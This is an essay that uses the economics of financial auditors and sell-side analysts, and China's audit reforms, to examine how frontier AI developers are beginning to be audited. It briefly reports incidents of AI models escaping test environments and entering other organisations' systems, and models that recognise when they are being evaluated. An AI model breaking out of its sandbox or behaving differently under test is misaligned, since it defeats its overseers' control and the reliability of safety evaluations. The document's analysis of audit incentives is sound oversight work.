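# Building a credible AI audit profession: lessons from auditors and analysts in emerging markets

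## Why is an auditor's or analyst's word hard to trust?

In an audit, an outsider examines a company's claims using non-public evidence and gives a conclusion others can rely on. Usually an accounting firm audits the company's annual accounts, and shareholders and lenders who will never see the ledgers rely on its conclusion. Audits are one kind of assurance, a broader term for checks that measure and communicate how far people can trust something. Analysts, who have many of the same readers, study companies and publish forecasts and recommendations for investors. They usually work for brokers, firms that buy and sell shares for customers.

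China and India built their audit and analyst professions within a few decades, while their stock markets were growing fast. They had to decide who could do the work, who would pay for it, and what should happen to people who did it badly. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now starting to hire outside auditors before any of these questions are settled. The underlying problem is that readers can hardly tell a good audit report or broker's note from a bad one, which is an old difficulty and has little to do with technology.

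### Why readers cannot check the work

*Financial Assurance* (2024), by the US government's telecommunications and information agency (the NTIA), describes the American system of financial auditing as a possible model for AI. A standard-setting body writes the rules, and an independent certified professional checks a company's disclosures against them so that investors can rely on the information. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, reviews the company's controls, and signs a report. If the auditor objects to something in the accounts, adds a warning or declines to conclude, the report is a modified opinion. Otherwise it is clean.

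A clean audit report offers less assurance than many readers think. Sidani, El Masri and Ghanem (2025) stress in *Auditing Reimagined* that the assurance is only "reasonable". Even a careful auditor can miss a fraud, so a company that collapses a month after a clean report may still have had a good audit. And when the accounts are honest, a diligent auditor and one who never opened the files will both issue a clean report, and the two reports will read the same.

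Economists call a service like this a credence good. The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot verify the quality even after consuming it (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020). Car repair is the standard example, although a car's owner can at least check whether it starts after the repair.

Lawsuits mostly don't establish afterwards whether an auditor did the job properly. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021) collected the allegations against auditors in 141 enforcement cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, and in 153 investor lawsuits that courts had not dismissed. The most common allegation, made in 200 cases, was that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence. In 122 cases, the auditor was accused of lacking independence from the client. Almost none of the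 lawsuits went to trial, because the parties settled, and nobody found out whether the allegations were true.

Oversight bodies are independent of the profession, and they inspect auditors and can punish them. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) pools their inspection results from around the world. In IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), 292 of 836 inspected audits of listed companies, or 35%, had at least one significant deficiency, up from 26% in 2022. A deficiency means that the auditor fell short of the auditing standards, but the accounts may still have been right. A shareholder can't do much with the figure either, because 33 of the 41 regulators that publish findings on individual audits withhold the audit firm's name, and only one names the audited company.

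Audits look better when they are judged by accuracy. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure because the purpose of an audit is to give confidence that the accounts are fair, and it finds that American public-company audits appear more accurate than most people suppose. However, this measure can count only the errors that eventually surface.

### Finding a problem and reporting it

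DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, supplied one of the two definitions that researchers cite most. Audit quality is the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols:

quality = P(find) × P(report, once found)

An auditor who finds eight in ten misstatements but reports only half of them ends up reporting four in ten, no better than a mediocre colleague who finds four in ten and reports them all. Finding misstatements takes skill, but reporting them depends on whether the auditor can afford to be honest. The first problem is that, under the client-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Shareholders may need the audit, but *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) quotes an American commission of inquiry that in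 1978 named the buyer as "management of the corporation".

Simunic and Stein also describe DeAngelo's account of how this gives the client leverage over the auditor. The first year of an audit is expensive because the staff have to learn how the company works. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid below cost and earn the money back through higher fees in later years. If the client leaves early, the firm loses that later profit. But an auditor who covers for one client risks losing all the others if the truth comes out. DeAngelo treated the income from those other clients as a kind of bond, and concluded that big firms would be more independent because they have more to lose.

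Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded, because nobody had shown that the learning curve in auditing was significant and they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague. The second objection seems right. An auditor with a lot to lose has a reason to report what they find, and may look harder, but they don't become more skilled at detecting breaches.

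The trade-off itself survives these objections, and it fits on one line. An auditor who has found a misstatement, and who cares only about money, reports it if

p × (L + R) > V

Here p is the chance that silence is exposed, L is the penalty (fines, damages), R is the future income lost with the licence or reputation, and V is the value of keeping the client. Silence earns V but has an expected cost of p × (L + R). We assume that reporting loses the client and costs nothing else. This is crude, because some clients accept bad news and stay, in which case reporting costs less than V.

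Take an example with invented numbers. Keeping the client is worth $2 million. Exposure would bring a $5 million penalty and destroy $10 million of future income, and the chance of exposure is 10%. The expected cost of silence is 10% × $15 million, or $1.5 million, so the auditor keeps quiet. Any one of four changes reverses the decision:

| Change (invented figures, $ million) | p × (L + R) | V | Auditor's choice |
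|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% × (5 + 10) = 1.5 | 2 | Silence |
| Inspection raises p to 15% | 15% × (5 + 10) = 2.25 | 2 | Report |
| Fines and damages raise L to 11 | 10% × (11 + 10) = 2.1 | 2 | Report |
| A more valuable licence raises R to 16 | 10% × (5 + 16) = 2.1 | 2 | Report |
| A change in who pays lowers V to 1 | 10% × (5 + 10) = 1.5 | 1 | Report |

The chance of exposure multiplies everything the auditor stands to lose, so a low chance is hard to make up for. At 1%, the auditor would have to stand to lose more than $200 million for honesty to be more profitable than dishonesty, and few audit firms own that much.

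### What moves each term

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates something close to p. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light in 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies had been Andersen clients, and all of them suddenly had new auditors, journalists and short sellers going through their books. If those companies had been no more prone to fraud than others beforehand, as the paper's checks and earlier research suggest, then the extra frauds found among them show how many normally stay hidden. The paper estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. This is an upper bound, because even heavy scrutiny misses some frauds. An auditor's own p should be lower still, because someone must also show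 that the auditor knew about the fraud.

Inspection can improve audit quality. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compares audit firms before and after criticism by inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American oversight body. Where inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits of internal controls (a company's own checks against errors in its accounts), auditors later issued more adverse opinions on those controls. A more direct method is the backcheck, in which someone else repeats an auditor's measurement unannounced to see whether the first was true. Backchecks work better for things a second person can measure, such as smoke from a chimney, than for judgements about the value of a loan.

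A court can order a very large penalty L, but the firm may end up paying less. Sidani and colleagues recount how an American court ordered one of the four biggest accounting firms to pay $625 million for failing to uncover a long-running fraud at Colonial Bank. The case later settled for $335 million.

R depends on what an auditor can lose besides money already earned. Licensing, a legal rule that only approved persons or firms may do certain work, makes the loss total if the licence is worth having and somebody is willing to revoke it. Certification recognises that a person has shown competence, usually by examination, but is weaker because the law need not require it. In accreditation, an official or industry body recognises that an organisation is competent to audit or certify others. Reputation is supposed to work without any of these, but it may have little effect when the bad news comes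 from an inspector. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier evidence that American audit firms lose no significant market share after an unfavourable inspection report.

The client controls V, and companies use it for opinion shopping, which means changing auditors, or threatening to, in order to get a more favourable report. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal control opinion shopping and audit market competition*, conclude that American companies succeed in shopping for clean opinions on their internal controls, mostly in places where audit firms compete hard for business. Competition normally improves quality because customers leave bad suppliers, but an audit client may want a bad audit.

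An auditor who reports bad news about one client may also lose business from others. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, studied what happens to audit offices that issue adverse opinions on internal controls. Such an opinion embarrasses management, though it reflects well on the auditor. Each additional adverse opinion was associated with 2.2% lower client growth and 6.1% lower fee growth at that office over the following year. These figures exclude clients that received an adverse opinion and then left. Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* gives a later figure of 2.8% for client growth. These are correlations, and an office with troubled clients may grow slowly for other reasons. But if even part of the effect is causal, V includes business that the auditor has not won yet.

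It also falls on one person, the partner (a senior member of the firm) who leads the audit. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) found that partners who issued an adverse opinion were more likely to lose assignments the next year and ended up with lower fees and less prestigious clients. *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* (Bakke and Rowe, 2026) adds that the effect appears stronger when the client matters a lot to the firm's income. This complicates DeAngelo's argument, because the firm may have every reason to protect its name while the partner making the decision has a career that depends on keeping clients happy.

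Stopping companies from choosing and paying their own auditors addresses V directly. Researchers tried a version of this with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The inequality leaves out two common remedies, training and ethics codes. Training makes auditors more likely to find a problem, but no more willing to report it. Ethics codes try to make auditors report even when the inequality fails, by making silence shameful as well as risky. The inequality also leaves out the option to resign. An auditor who resigns gives up V and limits the exposure to L, but outsiders have to guess the reason. In *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?*, Sundgren studied small Swedish companies that had failed and found that auditor resignations were associated with suspected accounting fraud.

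### The analyst's version

Companies do not pay the analysts who study them, which should make analysts easier to trust, but how much easier depends on who employs them. The SEC's investor guide *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, last updated in 2010, distinguishes "buy-side" analysts, who advise the funds they work for and benefit when their recommendations are good, from "sell-side" analysts, who work for brokers and write for the brokers' customers. Independent analysts sell their research, often by subscription.

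Sell-side analysts, who work for brokers, have a conflict of interest. Brokers usually give research away and earn commissions when customers trade, and favorable reports tend to prompt customers to buy. Many brokers also have an investment banking arm that helps companies issue shares, which can bring in more than either commissions or research. A company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst has just told the public to sell its shares. Some firms even tied analysts' bonuses to the banking deals they landed, until rule changes approved in 2002 barred pay linked to specific deals. Analysts also make better forecasts when they talk regularly with management, and management can stop talking to an analyst who writes a negative report.

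In the inequality, V is the commissions, banking fees and access. L is usually close to zero because a wrong forecast is not an offence, and p is low because deliberate optimism looks just like an honest mistake. Analysts have one advantage over auditors, which is that a forecast has a date on it, so readers can compare it with what happened. A hundred forecasts that all err upwards are hard to explain as honest mistakes, although a single miss proves nothing.

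American authorities once made L large. They accused a group of investment banks of publishing optimistic research to win banking clients, and the banks agreed to pay $1.4 billion and restructure their research departments. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* that the case for investors as victims holds only if analysts inflate their recommendations and investors take them at face value. Investors who know about the conflict of interest can protect themselves by discounting every "buy", but then an honest "buy" carries less weight too.

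The SEC consented to end the remaining special terms of that settlement after the banks argued that a 2015 rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, made them unnecessary (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). FINRA reports that the court has since approved the change.

### Why fast growth makes it harder

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, which has long-established audit firms, busy courts and investors who want audits. A fast-growing market is short of all three. When hundreds of companies list their shares within a few years, each needs an auditor, and there are too few trained people, so auditors are less likely to find problems even when they are honest. Many of the audit firms are new and small. They have few other clients to lose, so the bond in DeAngelo's argument is small, and one big client may provide most of their income. Where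 courts are slow or have never handled an investor lawsuit, L is lower, and so is p, because litigation is one way hidden problems come out.

Growth also has some opposite effects. When new companies list every month, an auditor can replace a lost client more easily, which lowers V. A licence to work in a booming market is also worth more than one in a stagnant market. How much these effects offset the others is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between countries.

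In a new market, the state often wants audits before investors do, because it is trying to get a stock exchange running and needs the paperwork that goes with one. Companies then need a signed report to list, and care little who signs it. In the theory that Simunic and Stein describe, by contrast, managers hire a credible auditor because a respected name reassures investors, who cannot see whether the managers are honest. That gives a strict auditor something to sell. When companies only need a signature, nobody pays extra for strictness, so a reputation for it earns nothing and R reduces to the licence. The state grants that licence, and may also own the company being audited.

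## Who audits AI companies today, and how does the work differ from auditing accounts?

The American government has asked for AI audits before anyone has agreed what a good audit looks like, much as governments with new stock markets once did with audited accounts. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI). The companies promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. A few research organisations already do this kind of work, at the companies' invitation and on terms that vary by company.

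### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, though later White House statements list SpaceX in place of xAI. One of the accord's two pages holds the signatures.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks. First, the company monitors what its models can do, whether they behave as intended, and any cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks they pose. It also keeps them from breaking into computer systems. Second, an internal team tests whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems that come up. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and must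 make sure the company acts on them.

Large banks and listed companies organise their checks in much the same way. The outside auditor judges the controls, so the work is more like an audit of a company's internal controls than an audit of its accounts. A company with a dangerous model could get a clean report if its controls caught the danger and the board heard about it. Checking the controls may be sensible, but a reader who takes the report as a judgement of the model's safety will be misled.

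Companies have recently reported incidents relevant to the clause about breaking into computer systems. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These companies came forward themselves, but an outside auditor is more useful for incidents that a company would rather keep quiet about.

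The White House published the accord's first dates on 3 December, after a meeting with the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the statement. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce its plan for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

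Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the company to write the standards it would be audited against. An auditor who arrives early could help improve those standards, but would then be auditing their own work. The companies promised an internal team and an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", but their statement doesn't make clear whether the auditor would also do the monitoring. An auditor who monitors a model every day is one of the company's controls, and somebody else would have to judge whether that control works.

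Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking any of these promises. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies may decide how much oversight they get and what it covers. The accord adds nothing to the penalty L in the previous section's inequality, where an auditor reports a problem if p × (L + R) > V.

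The accord may still lead to something firmer. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start", Duball reports. Investors can also sue a company that sells shares to the public if it makes false statements about its safety checks, and Anthropic has already published a prospectus for its first share sale.

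### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord does not define who may do the external audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. If the evaluator also helped design the controls, it has judged its own work, and customers may read a limited finding as approval of the whole system even when the scope left out the main risks.

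Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit if companies had to hire accredited firms. That is a reason to be careful with Desai's remedies, which include minimum qualifications for assessors, but anyone can confirm the complaint that the accord lacks these definitions. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, so AI auditing has adopted the client-pays model by default.

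Desai also separates two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Few people have both. The AICPA (the professional body for American accountants) and AIUC (a company that certifies AI agents) have begun to sell both kinds of expertise together. An accountant examines a company's security controls as usual, and AIUC's certification adds quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents.

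### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the six signatories already have outside evaluators working within the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

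Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work full-time at large banks. The comparison is fair for access, but bank examiners have legal powers and work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic let them in.

OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, with the safety research organisations Apollo Research and Transluce, and with Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models when they produce an answer. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

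Both arrangements give readers a report in the evaluator's own words about what went on inside the company. Financial audits rarely do this, since the standard audit report is mostly fixed text. Redactions are the weak point, because readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a trade secret or something embarrassing, and have to trust the evaluator to protest if the company abuses its right to redact. Delays can do as much harm, because a report published after the company has replaced the model is only of historical interest.

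It is less clear whether these evaluators are auditors. They are outsiders who see non-public evidence, but an audit also ends in a conclusion that others can rely on, and a research report on some aspects of a model may not contain one. The accord's wording covers "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps cite the evaluators they already use to meet it.

### What three states require

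In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

New York and California rely on disclosure instead. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers, compares their laws. From 1 January 2027, New York will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they manage serious risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks but gives companies 15 days to report an incident. It protects employees who report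 problems.

Disclosure laws can improve audits even though they don't require any. A published framework gives an auditor a list of claims to check. Incident reports let the public check the auditor, because a serious incident soon after a clean report will make people ask what the auditor looked at. Both incident reports and employees who can speak up safely raise p, the chance that silence is exposed.

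The Illinois law will create demand for audits, but companies may want little more than a signature, as in new stock markets. That risk depends on how strictly the state decides who may sign.

### What a full AI audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best.

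Verifying a company's claims is an audit in the ordinary sense. Evaluating its practices against standards goes further, because a company can describe bad practices truthfully. It is not a financial auditor's job to tell a company that its strategy is reckless, as long as the accounts describe the results correctly. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry.

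They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; system behaviour the developer did not intend; theft of a model or its users' data; and social effects of wide use, such as addiction. An auditor who tests only the finished model would miss many of these risks. A company may use a model internally for months without releasing it, or have good safeguards that managers can switch off when a deadline is near. The auditor should therefore look at the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety.

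Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly reports on a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Recommended near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
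| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors cannot reach the upper two levels, for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to know that the model being tested is the one customers use, that the company has disclosed all its training runs, and that nobody edited the records beforehand. A financial auditor who doubts a company's bank balance can write to the bank, but an AI auditor has few such third parties to ask. The cloud provider that supplies the computing power might be one, although some AI companies own their data centres.

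AAL-4 also demands more than financial auditing, which provides only reasonable assurance and is still in use despite that limit. AAL-2 is probably the fairer comparison with an accounting firm's annual audit. It requires no new technology, but companies would have to give auditors more access.

The proposal also describes how outside assessments worked at the start of 2026. Most used only public information and publicly available products. When a developer let assessors see more, the two sides signed a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely saw, and the developer could substantially influence when the work happened, what it covered and what came out. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have since improved on this, but those are only two of the six companies.

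To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and industry, in either direction. They propose standard contract terms to make opinion shopping harder. They also recommend accreditation, other ways of paying auditors, legal protection for those who act in good faith, and a body to oversee auditors.

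The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that would gain business or influence if its recommendations succeeded, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC. Schellman's chief executive has the same conflict of interest. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because people with experience of AI audits mostly work for organisations that do them. They matter most when the authors recommend more auditing, and less when the authors admit that they can't do half of what their own scale describes.

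### What researchers have called an audit

The research literature on AI audits shows little sign of a profession. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 that treat system integration as part of an AI audit, which means examining how a model works with other software, its users and its surroundings. The researchers borrowed the idea from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The failure lay in how the parts fitted together, since Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review and the pilots lacked training for the resulting errors.

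More than half of the 58 documents do not specify who the auditor is. Those that use the word "auditor" mostly leave out the person's position, qualifications and skills. About two-thirds describe audits in which several kinds of people share the work, often including the system's developers. Davis and colleagues conclude that in most cases "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee". Around two-thirds of the documents only propose or sketch a way of auditing, rather than apply an existing one.

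The documents also disagree on what to look for. Davis and colleagues counted 33 qualities that the audits were supposed to assess, including accuracy, fairness and trust, with an average of seven per document. Fewer than one in twenty documents refer to an established standard or certification. In some documents, the claims go beyond what the auditors tested. For example, one audit of skin cancer recognition systems measured only how well the models classified images, not how well they work in a clinic.

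These numbers come from a narrow and somewhat old sample. The team searched academic databases in November 2024, so it missed the embedded evaluators and probably much of what companies and campaigners do. A third of the documents concern healthcare, and fewer than 30% deal with AI that is general-purpose, generative or multi-modal (able to handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images). A hospital whose own doctors check a scanner's software may not need an outside auditor. The review supports the claim that the word "audit" has had no fixed meaning in AI better than it supports the claim that nobody knows how to audit a frontier developer.

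### How the work differs from auditing accounts

DeAngelo's argument, in which the income from other clients acts as a bond, works badly in a market with six large clients. Suppose an auditor has N clients who each pay the same fee, v, and there are no fines. If the auditor hides a problem and gets caught, the other N − 1 clients leave. If the auditor reports the problem, only the one client leaves. Reporting then pays if

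p × (N − 1) × v > v, or p > 1 / (N − 1)

A 1% chance of exposure is enough to keep an auditor with 101 clients honest. The chance has to be 20% for an auditor with six clients and 33% for one with four. Dyck and colleagues estimated that at most about a third of American corporate frauds come to light, so reputation alone could not be relied on to keep an AI auditor with four clients honest.

A large accounting or cybersecurity firm has many clients outside AI, so it has more to lose, but it is less likely to have people who understand how a frontier model behaves. The specialists who do understand have few other clients, and some also depend on the company for access. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs that access, just as an analyst needs access to managers, and the value of the access is part of V. One advantage of a small market is that a single oversight body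 could review every audit in it, whereas inspectors of financial audits have to pick a sample.

Accountants also agree on what counts as a mistake. Detailed standards set out when a company should record a sale and how it should value a building, so an auditor can say that a figure departs from them. Some questions require judgement, particularly about loans that may never be repaid, but nobody disputes that revenue should be real. AI has no agreed level of risk at which a model counts as safe enough, and until someone defines a breach, an auditor's chance of finding one means little.

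This problem is smaller for claims about what a company did. Auditors can already use accountants' skills to check whether it ran the tests it promised in its safety framework, or told the state about an incident within 72 hours. But a claim that a model will not help someone build a weapon is a forecast about everything users might try. It has more in common with an analyst's forecast than with last year's accounts, except that there is no date on which readers could compare it with the result.

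Last year's accounts don't change during an audit, but an AI system can. Companies adjust their models, the software around them and the instructions they run on, and users find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. On that timescale, even the quarterly retests in the accountants' new AI product leave long gaps, and annual audits like those Illinois will require could be out of date for most of the year.

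Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors attach conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when those conditions no longer hold. A report might apply only to one version of a model with a particular filter switched on. Auditors would periodically examine in depth the things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the parts that change daily. This seems workable, though it makes the auditor a permanent presence at the company, and someone who spends every week with the same engineers may find it harder to write a harsh report about them.

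Another difference from accounting is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would otherwise. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports increased signs that the model knows when it is being evaluated. Managers also tidy their records before an audit, but a ledger doesn't change because someone is reading it. A closer comparison is with the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until the tests were over.

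Investigators found the problem with the cars by measuring exhaust on the open road. AI auditors can try something similar by studying records of real use or building tests that look just like it. They can also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test. These methods all need far more access than asking questions through the public product, so the last difference, secrecy, becomes more serious.

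A financial auditor normally has a legal right to see a company's books, whereas an AI evaluator sees only what its contract allows. Some of the companies' caution is justified, because a stolen model can't be recalled and a detailed description of a weakness can help an attacker, but some is not. Davis and colleagues note that auditors of medical devices and of company IT systems get full access, even though those industries have trade secrets too. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that other industries already use, such as showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full report could then go to the board and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public gets a shorter version.

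Financial auditing is not very open either, since regulators that publish findings on individual audits almost never name the audited company. But a shareholder who distrusts an audit can still read the company's full accounts, and no equivalent document exists for the safety of an AI model.

### Where AI is easier to audit

Some parts of the work are easier than in finance, mainly because an auditor can repeat a test. Nobody can recount the goods that were in a warehouse last December, but if a developer keeps an exact copy of a model, a second auditor can rerun the first auditor's tests a year later, at little cost and without telling the first auditor. This backcheck raises the chance that a careless or dishonest report gets exposed. Because models can give different answers to the same question, the second auditor should compare failure rates over many runs and ignore small differences.

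AI auditors can also collect far more evidence. An accountant samples some invoices and infers the rest, while a tester can put a model through thousands of situations overnight. If the model never misbehaves in n independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.1%, which would still allow a model that handles ten million requests a day to misbehave up to 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test situations resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The second assumption may not hold if the model recognises tests.

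The same tests can be run on all six companies' models, which makes them easier to compare. If one auditor passes a model that fails when others test it, that auditor will need to explain why. Companies sell access to many of their models, so anyone with an account can look for failures, whereas investors can't inspect a company's ledger. Thousands of users can therefore check a clean report on a publicly available model from the day it comes out, though they can't examine internal models or safeguards.

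Rerunning a test doesn't help much with questions about people, such as whether managers overruled the safety team or whether the board committee read the reports it received. To answer them, an AI auditor has to read minutes, interview staff and decide whom to believe, as financial auditors do, and can be wrong in the same ways.

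## What happened when China made its auditors more independent?

In the 1990s the Chinese government set stricter standards for auditors and separated audit firms from the state bodies that owned them. Proposals for AI auditing similarly call for common standards and more distance between auditors and developers. After the reforms, Chinese auditors objected to far more accounts, but the firms that objected most lost market share to firms that objected less.

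### A profession built by the state

Under central planning, China had little use for independent auditors because the state owned and financed the factories. CICPA, the national institute for accountants, dates the profession's revival to 1980, when the Ministry of Finance brought back the certified public accountant qualification. The government issued regulations in 1986, and the institute was founded in 1988.

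According to *Audit Firm Size Effects in China's Emerging Audit Market*, the new accounting firms had few customers in the early 1980s because they could serve only businesses with a foreign affiliation. Then state companies began selling shares to individuals, stock exchanges opened in Shanghai and Shenzhen in 1990 and 1991, and investors needed accounts checked by someone other than the seller. By the end of 2003, China had nearly 5,000 accounting firms and 131,000 certified accountants.

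The early firms belonged to the state too. *Hooking‐up* (Dai, Yang and Lau, 2000) describes a rule that made every accounting firm attach itself to a government or educational institution, so a local government could own both a company and its auditor. The rule ended in 1993, when China also allowed partnerships and limited liability firms. That October it adopted the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Certified Public Accountants* (1993), which took effect at the start of 1994. Most firms stayed attached to their institutions anyway, and the paper links these ties to weak competition, a lack of independence and poor service.

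*Perspectives from mainland China, Hong Kong and the UK* (Macve 2020) contrasts China's audit profession, which the state built from the top down in about 25 years, with the British and American professions, which grew mostly from the bottom up over some 150. CICPA's first director-general, Ding Pingzhun, hoped to free several leading firms from their sponsors and merge them into a Chinese "Big One" to compete with the international firms. The merger never happened, but the ambition helps explain why the government cared about the size of audit firms as well as their independence.

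### Nine times as many objections

China adopted new auditing standards in the mid-1990s to make its capital markets more credible. In *The impact of improved auditor independence on audit market concentration in China*, DeFond, Wong and Li (1999) compared how often auditors issued modified opinions before and after the change, and tracked the auditors' market shares. Modified opinions became nine times as frequent.

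The new rate was nine times the old one and can't exceed 100%, so auditors had previously modified at most one report in nine, and probably far fewer. Companies' accounts can hardly have become nine times worse in so short a time, so most of the change must have come from the auditors.

DeFond and colleagues take the ninefold rise in modified opinions as a sign of greater independence. Some of the rise may reflect a change in paperwork, since standards tell auditors when to put a doubt in writing. But such standards can also help independence, because an auditor can tell an angry client that the rules required it. Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Does Size Still Matter?*, explain that researchers on China, including DeFond and colleagues, count a report as modified even if the auditor only adds an explanatory paragraph, so serious objections may not have risen ninefold.

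The large audit firms were the most likely to issue modified opinions, and their market share fell after the increase. DeFond and colleagues call this a "flight from audit quality" and conjecture that companies had no incentive to seek an independent auditor. They conclude that government regulation alone is not enough to create markets that foster auditor independence.

The ownership of Chinese companies makes the conjecture plausible. *Audit Firm Size Effects* describes a typical listing in which private investors could buy only a third of the shares, while state agencies or state companies kept the rest and could not trade them. Local governments picked which companies would list. The small shareholders probably wanted reliable accounts, but they had no independent directors or audit committees to act for them, so managers and controlling shareholders could ignore them.

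When companies leave large auditors for small ones, the harm depends on which companies leave. In an invented example, large and small auditors each audit 50 companies. The large ones modify 16% of their reports and the small ones 4%, for a total of ten modified reports. If 20 companies picked at random move from large auditors to small ones, the total falls to between seven and eight. But if the 20 include all eight companies whose reports the large auditors would have modified, and small auditors modify only a quarter of those eight reports, the total falls to four. The companies with the most to hide have the most reason to move, so a modest shift in market share can undo much of the new strictness.

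### Were companies really fleeing strictness?

The large audit firms' falling market share doesn't prove that clients left them to avoid scrutiny. China's stock market was growing quickly, and if newly listed companies hired small firms near home, the large firms' share would fall even if they kept every client. Small firms may also have been cheaper or known the local businesses better.

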